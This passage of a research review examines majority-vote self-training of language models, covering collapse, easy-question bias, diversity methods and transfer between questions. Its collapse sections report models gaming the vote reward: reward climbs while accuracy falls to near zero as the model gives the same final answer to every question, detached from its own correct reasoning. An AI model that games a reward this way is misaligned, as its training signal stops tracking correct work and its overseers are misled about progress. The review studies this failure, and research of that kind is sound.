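and turns the scores into probabilities. The first term depends on the question, but b_k is the same for every question. If an answer wins votes on several questions in a batch, training raises its b_k, which makes that answer more likely on all the other questions too. It then wins more votes, and b_k rises again.

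Suppose an answer has a probability of 1 percent on an unrelated question, where it is wrong. Raising b_k by 1 multiplies the answer's odds by 2.72, which raises its probability to about 2.7 percent. If b_k rises by 5 in total, the probability reaches 60 percent and the answer wins the vote.

The usual penalty for moving away from an earlier model does little to stop this. It adds up over all the tokens in a solution, so it is large when every step of the reasoning changes but very small when only the one or two tokens of the final answer change. Training can therefore increase agreement with the least penalty by changing the answer and leaving the reasoning alone.

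The proof shows that a model that gives the same answer to every question will keep doing so, and that a model close to this state will move towards it. It doesn't show that every run gets close to this state.

Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 competition problems from MATH, with eight reasoning paths per question. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, while accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent. The maximum reward appears to be 2, because a readable answer also earns a point. By the last 50 steps, nearly every answer was 1. That is the correct answer to about 2.4 percent of the questions, so always answering 1 would give about the same accuracy.

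One of the model's solutions shows how little its final answer had come to depend on its reasoning. The problem is to find the sum of the two values of x at which a graph has vertical asymptotes. The model correctly finds −2/3 and −1 and adds them to get −5/3, but then gives 1 as its final answer.

To test whether the answer tokens were responsible, the researchers stopped training on them, so the reward changed only the rest of each solution. Accuracy then stayed stable over ten passes through the data, and it collapsed again when they removed this restriction. With a quarter of the normal training signal on answer tokens, the run stayed stable. With half, it slowly got worse, and with three quarters, it collapsed quickly. This is stronger evidence than the matching curves of reward and accuracy, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the outcome changed with it.

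Accuracy can also collapse without majority voting. In the same study, three reward models scored the written reasoning instead of the final answer. Training against each one reduced accuracy from about 53 percent to between 0 and 2.2 percent within roughly 40 steps.

A larger model also held up better. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 76.3 to 79.8 percent under vote-rewarded training, then declined to 75.1 percent by the end of ten passes through the data. That decline is clear, but much smaller than the fall to 2.4 percent.

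### Rise and fall in longer runs

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on three other tests. With two of the sets, rewards based on the majority vote worked about as well as rewards based on true answers. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. On this set, the vote-trained model improved about as fast as the model trained on true answers at first, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the other model continued to improve slowly. At its peak, the vote-trained model had about three quarters of the other model's final accuracy.

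Each step used 16 questions, so the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 questions. If the program went through the set without repeats, accuracy began to fall before the model had trained on every question once, so repeated votes on the same question can't explain the fall. The errors must then have spread from one question to another, as in the account by Ye and colleagues.

When the collapse came, the reward and the model's distance from its original version suddenly jumped. Afterwards, the model answered every question with a nearly random string of tokens followed by the same final answer. Only the final answers had become uniform, so this was not a case of solutions growing alike. In the asymptote example, the reasoning was still sound when the answer was wrong.

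He et al. saw the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. They varied the temperature, the number of paths per question, the number of questions used for each update and the penalty for moving away from an earlier model. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices, the collapse still came at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the data.

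They attribute the timing of the collapse to how well the model's confidence matches correctness before training, not to engineering choices. Their own results support a weaker claim, that the starting model seems to determine which runs last longer but the settings also affect how long they last. Smaller batches and more paths per question made the models collapse sooner, but in about the same order. In one comparison, seven models trained with identical settings took between 14 and 195 steps to reach the point where almost no rewards were correct. The models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training on true answers.

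Whether training collapsed depended on the number of questions. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO, always for 600 steps with 32 questions per step. Runs with 32 or 128 questions stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. The model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set but only about once in the largest, which had 16,384 questions, so repetition can't have caused the collapse. Training stayed stable even on a set of 32 questions chosen because nearly all their majority answers were wrong.

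Both groups suggest that a model can reach full agreement on a small set by settling on an answer to each question separately, after which the reward no longer changes the model. On a large set, training keeps reaching new questions on which the reasoning paths still disagree, and giving the same answer to every question is an easier way to make them agree.

Training on a small set of problems is not always safe. In their 2026 study of majority-vote labels, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The model's majority answers were almost all wrong from the start, but their average vote share still climbed to nearly 100 percent. Accuracy fell from 0.8 percent to zero. Because accuracy had so little room to fall, the run mainly shows how confident a model can become in answers that are nearly all wrong.

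The same study tested five models on six question sets. By my count, ordinary vote-rewarded training ended with higher accuracy than the untrained model in 23 of the 30 cases, lower accuracy in four and a collapse in three. Two of the collapses were on AIME 2025, with the two models that had scored below 1 percent on it. The third was on the largest set, with 1,351 questions, where two other models also lost accuracy.

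### Why a few rounds of finetuning may only level off

Finetuning by rounds uses fixed labels, which remove most of the reward for giving every question the same answer. If 2.4 percent of the fixed labels are 1, a model that always answers 1 matches only 2.4 percent of them. When the current model labels each new batch, always answering 1 gets the full reward, because the model's own answers set the labels.

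Shafayat and colleagues tested this by collecting majority answers from the original model and keeping them fixed throughout a reinforcement learning run. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the best achieved with continuously updated labels. Updating the labels had brought little benefit and seems to have caused the instability.

Fixed labels block the shortcut of giving a single answer, but a model can still fit them so closely that it loses other abilities. In the earlier run by He and colleagues, the model matched every fixed label, and its score on other problems fell to zero.

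The two methods also differ greatly in how often they take new votes. Five rounds of finetuning give a wrong answer five chances to spread, while a 500-step run takes new votes at every step, each time with a slightly different model. Finetuning by rounds also leaves out the reasoning paths that lost the vote, so it never directly makes a correct minority answer less likely. It might still collapse after enough rounds, but five are too few to tell.

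### When easy questions fill the training set

The other explanation is that easy questions supply more of the training data than hard ones, although their solutions teach the model least. Suppose a model solves an easy question in 90 percent of its attempts, a medium one in 50 percent and a hard one in 10 percent. If a filter keeps every correct solution, the easy question supplies 60 percent of the training data, the medium one 33 percent and the hard one 7 percent.

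Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, measured this in models that answer questions about images. They sampled several solutions to each of 7,980 mathematical questions and kept those that reached the true answer, with no majority vote. In each of five iterations, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the latest correct solutions, so the effects could build up only through the data.

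The original data were spread fairly evenly over five difficulty levels. Of the solutions that Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct produced and the filter kept, 51.1 percent were from the easiest level and almost none were from the hardest. Over the iterations, questions the model always answered correctly took up more of the training set, and questions it solved in one attempt out of four took up less.

Accuracy rose quickly at first, then levelled off and in some runs fell. Sampling more solutions per question helped only at the start. With 16 solutions instead of four, accuracy was 3.9 points higher after the first iteration but 0.4 points lower after the fifth.

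The model was training less on hard questions, and its solutions to the hardest ones became 56.5 percent shorter over the iterations, ending at an average of 136 tokens. These solutions started out longer than the solutions to easy questions but ended up shorter.

The five-round medical test in *Better, Faster* also used an answer key, and its late decline may likewise be due to too many easy examples. Easy examples explain the shrinking gains less well, because the gains still shrank when the training set had more solutions to hard questions.

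Preference training runs short of questions in another way. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, trained a model on pairs of solutions, one that matches the label and one that doesn't. Ten solutions form 25 such pairs if they split five to five, nine if they split nine to one, and none if they all agree. As the model becomes more consistent, its easiest questions stop producing pairs first, and the supply of pairs shrinks unless new questions replace them.

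Jiao and colleagues had about 1.6 million math questions to draw on. They took labels first from GPT-4o, a stronger outside model, and later from the trained model's own majority answers, which worked better than the reverse order. The trained model, Mathstral-7B, improved from 58.3 to 68.6 percent on MATH, but it had so much outside help that the result is weak evidence of how far votes alone could have taken it. Jiao and colleagues describe the gains from the 2022 experiment by Huang and colleagues as limited and suggest model collapse as a possible reason.

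### Similar questions are not similar solutions

A training set can contain many different solution methods and still consist almost entirely of easy questions, or it can cover every level of difficulty with only one style of solution. Losing hard questions makes the set of questions less diverse, but a measure that compares solutions to the same question would not detect this.

Guo and colleagues tried two simple corrections that help separate the effect of easy questions from that of similar training data. The first repeated existing solutions to harder questions until every question with at least one correct solution appeared equally often, which added no new method or wording. With eight samples per question, accuracy after five iterations was 45.7 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for the ordinary loop. The second kept at most four solutions per question and reached 44.7 percent.

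The first correction makes the training set larger and the second makes it smaller, so the amount of training probably doesn't explain why both helped. The balance between questions seems to matter in itself, but correcting it did not remove the limit. With repeated solutions, accuracy peaked at 46.4 percent and fell slightly by the fifth iteration.

These corrections depend on having an answer key, which removes a hard question from the training set unless the model produces a correct solution. Majority voting always selects an answer, so hard questions stay in the set, often with the wrong answer. In the earlier example of four questions, filtering with an answer key would keep only the seven correct paths, four of them from the easiest question. Voting keeps paths that are spread more evenly across the questions, but five of them are wrong, and weighting all four questions equally would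 make the voted data slightly less accurate.

A voting loop may therefore do better with the opposite correction. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify by vote share without the true answers. The collapse came much later, and the model kept improving over several passes through the data. It reached accuracy comparable to that of a model trained on the whole set with true answers.

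## Whether keeping solutions varied prolongs the gains

If similar solutions cause the plateau, keeping them varied should delay it, as long as the majority answers are equally accurate and the model trains on the same amount of data. Most evidence so far shows only that solutions become more alike as the gains fade, so experiments that deliberately change how varied the solutions are provide a better test.

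### An experiment that would isolate solution style

Such an experiment would start with one model and one set of questions. The model samples, say, 64 solutions per question, and the researchers take the majority answer. From the solutions that reach that answer, they build three training sets with four solutions per question: one chosen at random, one chosen to cover as many methods as possible, and one in which all four solutions use the same method. They leave out of all three sets any question for which the model has only one method. They then train a separate copy of the model on each set, with the same questions, answers and number of solutions.

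The solutions should also match in length and in probability under the model, because those that use unusual methods may be longer or less probable. The number of passes over the data should match too, since Sumit and colleagues found that a second pass narrows a model's outputs much more than the first.

From the second round on, the three copies' majority votes would differ, so their labels would no longer match. Researchers could therefore run the experiment once with labels from an answer key, to test whether varied solutions directly help a model learn, and again with each copy's own votes, to measure that effect together with any effect of variety on the vote.

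Varied solutions prolong the gains only if accuracy keeps rising for more rounds than it does with random ones. Suppose accuracy over successive rounds goes 50, 56, 59, 60 and 60 percent with random solutions, and 50, 58, 61, 62 and 62 percent with varied ones. Variety has then raised the plateau by two points without delaying it. Detecting differences this small requires a large test. Near 60 percent accuracy, it takes about 4,800 questions to bring the standard error of the difference between two independent scores down to one point.

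No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions, but several meet some of them.

### The controls in the multiagent study

Over five rounds, the group of models that Subramaniam and colleagues trained kept improving, while the single model did not. Any of four differences could have helped the group. It had six trained models instead of one, which for Phi-3 means 24 billion parameters instead of 4 billion. It had separate generators and critics, and each copy trained on its own data. The final vote was among three different models instead of three samples from one.

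To test whether random variation would do as well as the group, the researchers finetuned a single model over several rounds with a sampling temperature of 2. It did worse than the group, but such a high temperature also causes more mistakes. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and at each one the model gives the right token a probability of 99 percent and a wrong token 1 percent. At a temperature of 1, all 20 steps are right 82 percent of the time. At a temperature of 2, the right token's probability falls to 91 percent, and all 20 steps are right only 15 percent of the time. So the control shows that variety from random sampling is not enough, but it doesn't hold solution quality fixed.

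In another control, all the agents shared one LLaMA-3 model, but each agent's prompt gave it an ID, such as GEN1 for the first generator, and a short role description. This scored 50.8 percent on MATH, compared with 57.4 percent for separately finetuned copies and 51.6 percent for ordinary debate without training. Different labels in the prompt are therefore not enough to produce the group's advantage. However, the IDs didn't give any agent a different method, and it is unclear from the paper whether this model was finetuned at all.

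The study also includes ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time. These are the MATH scores after one round of training, in percent, with standard errors of about 2 points:

| | GPT-3.5 | Phi-3 | Mistral | LLaMA-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full group | 60.6 | 58.8 | 22.5 | 57.4 |
| Group without summaries | 51.7 | 55.0 | 20.2 | 51.6 |
| Group without critics | 50.8 | 56.6 | 19.0 | 50.5 |
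| One finetuned model, with debate | 56.8 | 56.8 | 19.2 | 52.4 |
| One finetuned model, without debate | 48.9 | 50.2 | 17.2 | 48.8 |

Debate accounts for much of the group's score. It raises the single finetuned model's score by 2.0 to 7.9 points, to within 2.0 to 5.0 points of the full group's. The remaining gap must come from separate training and separate roles combined.

Separately trained generators don't close that gap without critics. On MATH they never beat the single model with debate, and across the study's three tests they were behind in eight of 12 comparisons. It's unclear from the paper whether these generators still debated. If they only voted, a closer comparison is a single model trained on plain majority votes and tested by majority vote over its own answers. That model scored 53.4, 48.6, 18.9 and 52.2 percent, so the generators were clearly ahead only with Phi-3.

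Summaries mattered about as much as separate training. Without them, each agent received the other agents' full solutions. Although the group's copies still trained separately, the group did worse than the single model with debate in every case except Mistral.

Larger groups did slightly better, but probably not because of their training. Going from three agents to five added 2.2 points for the trained group with GPT-3.5 and 1.6 with Phi-3. Untrained debate gained slightly more from the same change, 2.5 points with GPT-3.5 and 1.8 with Phi-3.

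The ablations in the table cover a single round, so they can't show why the gains lasted five rounds. A useful control would train every model copy in a group on the same pooled solutions, each in a different random order. If that group also kept improving, the benefit would come from having several models, not from keeping their solutions separate.

### Several models that learn from one another

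Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) compared joint and separate training more fairly in *Co-RL*. In joint training, two models answer the same questions, and each gets a reward when its answer matches the other model's majority answer. In separate training, the same two models each learn through ordinary vote-rewarded reinforcement learning. Both cases allowed eight samples per test question. The jointly trained models did better, both individually and when they voted together.

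Joint training tended to gain more over ordinary training when the two models disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.88 across 12 runs. By the end of training, two copies of the same model had the same majority answer on 79.8 percent of questions, compared with 68.4 percent for models from different families and 60.4 percent when one of those also trained on rephrased questions. The most varied version averaged 49.8 percent over four models and seven tests, while ordinary training averaged 47.9 percent. Joint training also lasted longer. With one pair of models, ordinary training collapsed late in the run and ended about 22 points lower on a set of 500 MATH problems.

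These results concern the models' mistakes more than their style. The paper explains them using a simplified question with one right and one wrong answer. If one model is right 90 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, the second would settle on the wrong answer by itself. When each learns from the other's vote, both settle on the right answer, because their chances of being right add up to more than 100 percent. This would work even if both models wrote in the same style. A partner from another family may also supply knowledge that the first model lacks and couldn't gain from any selection of its own solutions.

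Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared different numbers of models over many more rounds. They divided a fixed collection of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model and trained each copy on its own share. The copies then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided again for the next round.

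The measure of performance was *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The best number of copies of the model, meaning the number with the lowest average perplexity over all the rounds so far, rose with the number of rounds. With OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, a single copy did best over up to three rounds, and four copies did best over ten. With a 350-million-parameter model, 16 copies did best over ten rounds.

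Hodel and West scored each copy separately and averaged the results, so the advantage doesn't come from a vote among models. But their loop has no questions, answers or filter, and perplexity doesn't show whether a model reasons correctly. Each copy also trains on less data, only a sixteenth of the text when there are 16 copies. Hodel and West attribute part of the advantage to this, because training on less generated text can help once that text has become poor. They also argue that a model learns more from another copy's text than from its own, and their further checks suggest that the amount of data can't explain the whole result.

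### One model with deliberately different approaches

In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) tested solution diversity directly by changing the solutions that a single model trained on. They had Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, list several approaches to each programming problem and then solve the problem once with each approach given as an instruction. The model then trained on the solutions without the instructions. They used test cases instead of a majority vote to judge which programs were correct.

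The researchers concentrated on problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. These are the results on such problems from two collections that they didn't use for training:

| Training solutions per problem | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 ordinary samples, correct ones kept | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 64 samples at a temperature of 1.5, correct ones kept | 0.3% | 7.9% |
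| 4 listed approaches, correct ones kept | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 listed approaches, only incorrect ones kept | 1.1% | 14.8% |

Neither more sampling nor a higher temperature helped as much as the listed approaches. A larger number of correct solutions can't fully explain this advantage, because even incorrect solutions from the listed approaches helped more than ordinary correct samples. Planning could also contribute, since a solution that follows a plan may be a better training example than an ordinary one, even if the program fails. A version in which all four solutions follow the same plan would separate the effect of planning from that of variety.

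After this single round of finetuning, Gurung and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, using test cases for the reward. On the hard problems from the collection they had trained on, pass@1 rose from 0.7 to 5.5 percent for the model that started with ordinary samples, from 4.1 to 6.2 percent for the one that started with listed approaches, and from 3.5 to 7.2 percent for a variant that organised the approaches as a tree. The varied models finished higher but gained less during reinforcement learning, so variety raised their starting point more than it prolonged their improvement.

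When the amount of training data is fixed, adding solutions per problem also reduces the variety of questions. *Reasoning Path Divergence* (2025) describes training sets of 300 solutions, with either one solution per problem or two to five varied ones. A set with five per problem covers only 60 problems. A clean test should therefore compare four varied solutions per problem with four similar ones, rather than with one. Training on varied solutions also didn't make the output more varied on every problem. On problems that the model trained this way solved in at least 13 of 16 attempts, its solutions were less varied than those of a model trained on one solution per problem.

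### More variety over six rounds

In *DIVE*, Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) finetuned Mistral-7B on worked solutions, then ran six rounds of preference training while keeping the solutions varied. They used an answer key to decide which solutions were correct.

Their method, also called DIVE, changes two parts of the loop. It enlarges the pool of candidate solutions by drawing more samples per question and keeping all the solutions from earlier rounds. It also changes how the program selects up to five preference pairs per question. The program discards the most unusual solutions, picks one of the rest at random, and then repeatedly adds whichever solution most increases the variety of the selection. Qin and colleagues discard the most unusual solutions because selecting for variety alone could reduce accuracy.

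They report that diversity, measured by distinct word sequences and by embeddings, was 10 to 45 percent higher than with the standard loop. That range comes from the runs with 50 samples per question, where diversity was 32 to 45 percent higher on GSM8K and 11 to 20 percent higher on MATH. With ten samples per question, it was only 2 to 3 percent higher on MATH. The solutions to GSM8K questions also contained more distinct sequences of equations, so the added variety was not only in wording.

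DIVE hardly changed accuracy. With 50 samples, the best round of the standard loop scored 71.8 percent on GSM8K and 18.6 percent on MATH, compared with 72.2 and 19.4 percent for DIVE. The GSM8K test has 1,319 questions, so the standard error is about 1.2 points. The MATH scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests a test of 500 questions and a standard error of about 1.7 points. Coverage over 50 attempts was slightly lower with DIVE on both tests.

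Diversity fell from round to round in the standard loop and held steady or rose with DIVE, but accuracy typically peaked between the fourth and sixth rounds with every version of the method. Preventing the loss of variety therefore didn't noticeably delay the plateau in this setting, though a run of only six rounds would miss a small delay. Because the labels came from an answer key, the experiment can't show whether varied solutions prolong the gains by improving later votes.

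Much of the lost variety may also have had little value. In the standard loop, correct solutions to the easiest questions lost 43.8 percent of their diversity, compared with 19.7 percent for the hardest. A second way to solve a question is least useful when the model already answers it correctly at least 80 percent of the time.

### Rewarding unusual solutions that win the vote

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, came closer to testing this with majority voting. Their method, EVOL-RL, still rewards solutions that reach the majority answer, but it gives the largest rewards to those that least resemble the others. Majority solutions get between 0.5 and 1 and minority solutions between −1 and −0.5, so a minority solution can't outscore a majority one by being unusual.

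A program measures how unusual each solution is by comparing embeddings. It averages the solution's mean similarity to others in its group (majority or minority) with its similarity to the single closest solution, then subtracts the result from 1. Finally, it rescales the scores within each group to run from 0 to 1.

A model might write five solutions to the earlier question about the greatest common divisor of 315 and 108. Three use Euclid's algorithm in nearly the same words and one uses prime factors, and all four reach 9. The fifth uses the faulty shortcut and answers 3. With an ordinary vote reward, GRPO gives each of the first four solutions a score of +0.5. With EVOL-RL, the rewards are 0.5 for each use of Euclid's algorithm, 1 for prime factors and −1 for the shortcut. The scores become about +0.29 for each use of Euclid's algorithm and +1.03 for prime factors, so training reinforces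 the rarer solution about three and a half times as strongly as each of the common ones.

EVOL-RL also adds a reward for higher entropy, and it lets the probability of a well-rewarded solution rise further in one update than usual. Zhou and colleagues compared the full method with majority reward alone, using two Qwen3 models, three training sets and five tests. On average, pass@1 was 5.3 points higher with EVOL-RL, and pass@16 was 11.8 points higher. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model trained on the MATH questions and then took the AIME 2024 competition test:

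| | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 32.4% |
| Majority reward alone | 12.1% | 23.2% |
| EVOL-RL | 20.7% | 47.6% |

EVOL-RL also prolonged the gains. At first, entropy fell and solutions became shorter both with EVOL-RL and with majority reward alone. Majority accuracy on AIME 2025 then levelled off with majority reward alone, while with EVOL-RL it kept rising and settled at a higher level. Correct minority solutions also survived more often with EVOL-RL. Among questions where the majority answer was wrong, the share with at least one correct solution in the minority fell from 46.6 to 34.4 percent over a full run with majority reward alone, but stayed at about 50 percent with EVOL-RL.

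This comparison changes three things at once, but another experiment changes only the novelty reward. Here β is the width of the reward range within each group, so the normal setting is 0.5, and 0 means that novelty earns nothing. The model trained on 500 MATH problems, and the table averages its results on those problems, two AIME tests and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science:

| β | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
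|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| 0.5 | 38.4% | 67.0% |
| 1.0 | 36.7% | 61.8% |
| 1.5 | 26.5% | 56.1% |
| 2.0 | 19.5% | 52.0% |

Adding a moderate novelty reward while keeping the rest of the training method the same improved pass@1, but the gain came mainly from the AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each. On the 500 training problems, pass@1 rose only from 79.3 to 79.8 percent. The size of the effect also depends on the training questions. When the model trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems instead, removing the novelty reward lowered pass@1 on AIME 2025 by only 1.2 points, while removing the entropy reward lowered it by 10.5.

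Better labels could explain part of the improvement, because a model that keeps more correct alternatives may vote more accurately later. To test the method with reliable labels, Zhou and colleagues added all three changes to reinforcement learning with an answer key. Pass@1 was 8.5 points higher than with standard GRPO on AIME 2024 and 7.1 points higher on AIME 2025, and better votes can't explain those gains because the labels came from the answer key. *FlowBalance* (Huang, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) also used an answer key. Its accuracy stayed near its peak for 400 steps, while standard GRPO declined after about 180. Its correct solutions were also more varied, but the method replaces the whole training objective and uses extra information such as reference solutions, so variety may not be the cause.

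### Useful variety and noise

Some variation is noise that only adds mistakes or changes the wording. The novelty experiment shows that rewarding unusual solutions too heavily can turn useful variety into noise. At β = 1.5, the most unusual minority solution gets the same reward as the least unusual majority one. Above that, some minority solutions get a larger reward than some majority ones, and pass@1 falls well below its level without any novelty reward.

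Raising the temperature has a similar limit. In the programming study, a temperature of 1.5 improved ordinary sampling, but far less than listing approaches did. In Hodel and West's experiments, a temperature of 2 made perplexity much worse when there were many models.

Rewording is harder to rule out. Zhou and colleagues had another language model rewrite 300 solutions without changing the reasoning. The average similarity between a solution and its rewritten version was 0.834, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same question. They conclude that rewording adds little reward. But if distance is one minus similarity, rewriting alone moved a solution 0.166, about half the 0.319 between different solutions. The measure does capture some differences in method, since a language model's judgments matched its ranking on 83.9 percent of sampled pairs. The model also judged that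 pairs of correct solutions used different approaches 11.1 percent of the time before training and 22.2 percent afterwards, but this result rests on only 25 and 51 pairs, and there is no matching figure for majority reward alone.

Longer solutions are another possible explanation for the gains. Between steps 40 and 105 of one run, EVOL-RL's average solution grew from 593 to 1,983 tokens, while the average with majority reward alone fell from 524 to 488. Longer reasoning could improve accuracy even if every solution used the same method.

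The novelty reward also changes how much a model can learn from easy questions. With an ordinary vote reward, a question has no further effect once all its solutions agree, but EVOL-RL still ranks those solutions by novelty, so training on the question continues. Assigning the same spread of rewards at random within the majority would test whether this matters. Another run could compare each solution only with others of similar length. If the advantage over majority reward alone disappeared with random rewards but survived the length restriction, it would be much harder to attribute to anything except the variety of the solutions.

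## Whether a model can surpass its own first vote

If a model learned each question separately, it could not become more accurate than its first majority vote, because training would only make each majority answer more common. In the 100-question example, that limit was 70 percent.

If majority accuracy rises, some wrong majorities must have become right, so the first vote isn't a strict limit. It is harder for a single sampled path to become more accurate than the first vote. Most of the evidence concerns gains in majority accuracy.

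### How one question can correct another

A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so a method that training reinforces on one question can become more common on others. In the earlier example of finding the greatest common divisor of 315 and 108, 55 percent of paths use the faulty shortcut and reach 3, while 45 percent reach 9. If 3 wins the vote, the update multiplies its odds by 1.65. But suppose Euclid's algorithm wins on 20 other questions in the same batch, and each of those wins multiplies the odds of 9 on this question by 1.04. Together they multiply those odds by 2.19, which more than offsets the factor of 1.65 from the wrong vote. The share of paths that reach 9 rises to about 52 percent, so the majority answer is now correct.

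The same process can also make the model worse. If the shortcut wins the vote on the other 20 questions, the share of paths that reach 9 falls to about 18 percent.

In the 2022 experiment, PaLM's majority-vote accuracy on GSM8K test questions rose after it trained on different questions, an early sign that training on some questions can help a model answer others.

### Single paths compared with the first vote

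Zuo and colleagues report the stronger result. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a set of AMC competition problems, and its single-sample accuracy ended more than 20 percentage points above the accuracy of its first majority vote over 16 sampled answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also surpassed its first majority vote over 64 sampled answers on every test they compared.

The size of this effect depends heavily on how well the first vote does. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives a much higher starting point for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

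| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path before training | 7.7% | 28.6% | 32.7% |
| Vote over 16 paths before training | 19.2% | 49.4% | 65.0% |
| One path after vote-rewarded training | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |

By these figures, the trained model surpassed its first vote only on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The AMC result is hard to reconcile with a lead of more than 20 points. Differences in prompts, temperature or the limit on solution length could explain the discrepancy.

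Some of the improvement on MATH-500 may also have little to do with mathematics. Before training, the model solved 25.9 percent of the easiest problems and 22.3 percent of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. When Zuo and colleagues trained it on the easiest problems alone, its accuracy on them rose to 71.2 percent and its average solution shrank from 2,339 to 624 tokens. The untrained model probably failed to finish many solutions or to state its answers in a readable form. Learning to do both helps on almost every question, so it can help a model surpass its first vote without improving its reasoning.

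A model that has already learned to follow instructions has less to gain in this way. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, tested vote-rewarded training and three related methods on 83 AMC problems with one such model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Its first vote was right on 83.1 percent of the problems. The four methods raised single-sample accuracy from 66.0 percent to between 69.6 and 71.0 percent, still far below the first vote. Even a much longer run with true answers reached only 79.6 percent.

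### Why wrong votes may do little damage

A wrong majority answer can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose that three of 16 paths give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other 12 give 12 different wrong answers. The vote rewards the three wrong paths and not the correct one, so four rewards are wrong. The other 12 paths correctly get nothing, so 75 percent of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, only 37 percent of the first majority answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right, but 92 percent of the rewards were.

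That second figure makes the training signal look better than it is. Under GRPO, each of the three paths with the popular wrong answer would score +2.08 in this example, while the correct path would score −0.48, the same as each of the 12 paths with other wrong answers. The accurate rewards discourage scattered errors, but this question's own rewards do not favour the right answer.

Wilson and colleagues look for that help in the other questions. A training update adds up the pushes from every question in a batch. If the errors push the model in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, while a useful push that many questions share keeps growing. For B pushes of typical length s, the length of the total is

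s × √(B × (1 + (B − 1)ρ)),

where ρ is the average alignment between two pushes. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With 256 questions, the total is 16 times as long as a typical push when ρ is 0, and about 41 times as long when ρ is 0.022. The researchers measured an alignment of 0.022 for training on true answers with Qwen3-4B-Base, on questions where the majority was right. The errors introduced by voting had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as for random rewards.

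They also compared the directions of whole updates on five Qwen and Llama models. Two updates based on true answers, each using a different half of the questions, had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each question's effect on the update is specific to that question. Replacing the true answers in one half with majority-voted answers hardly changed the similarity. After correcting for the choice of questions, they estimated a similarity of about 1 between the average update from voted answers and the average update from true answers.

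A further test changed the kind of error but not its frequency. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, reversing a random 20 percent of the correct rewards left the corrected similarity at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that took the reward from the longest correct solutions and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones lowered the similarity to 0.29. When the rule affected about 30 percent of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

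In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority but at least one correct path. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update from the votes would still make correct paths more likely on 82 percent of these questions. Nearly all of this improvement came from the other questions.

The transfer also extended to problems outside the training set. Among 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of vote-rewarded training, 13 of those 66 answers had become correct, about three times as many as would change by chance in a new set of samples. Only 4.4 percent of the correct majority answers became wrong.

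Majority accuracy on all 500 problems rose only modestly, however, from 74.7 to 77.2 percent after training on votes, compared with 84.5 percent after training on true answers. Single-sample accuracy rose by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 points with true answers. Training on votes therefore produced about 90 percent of the single-sample gain from true answers, but only about a quarter of the majority gain.

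The theory also suggests that voting should fail when errors are shared, because shared errors don't cancel. Ye and colleagues' account of collapse involves such an error, a growing bias towards one final answer on every question. The 20 steps may have been too few for this bias to take over. Over nine steps in the same run, the accumulated error grew roughly as T^0.59, where T is the number of steps. When their signs were randomised, the same errors grew as T^0.54, so the real errors already had a small shared component.

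### Training on 32 mostly wrong answers

He and colleagues tested transfer under harsher conditions. They sampled 64 solutions to each question in the DAPO set and picked 32 questions on which a wrong answer had more than 40 percent of the votes. They then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on these questions, using the majority vote of eight sampled solutions as the answer. At a few early steps, one or two of the majority answers were right, and after 100 steps none were. The model's solutions converged on wrong answers, yet its accuracy improved on two other sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

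Those gains can't have come from correct labels. The model may have learned to finish its solutions and present its answers clearly, or become more consistent on questions where its most common answer was already right. Gkountouras and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random or deliberately wrong rewards. A run on the same 32 questions with random rewards would show whether the votes contributed anything.

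A smaller experiment by He and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They trained the model on six problems, one at a time, and rewarded confidence instead of agreement with a vote. The most highly rewarded solution was usually wrong, but training on each problem changed the model's greedy answers to two other problems from wrong to right. Those two were favourable test cases, though, because they were also the two that the model had learned to answer correctly when it trained on them directly.

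### Training towards a worked solution

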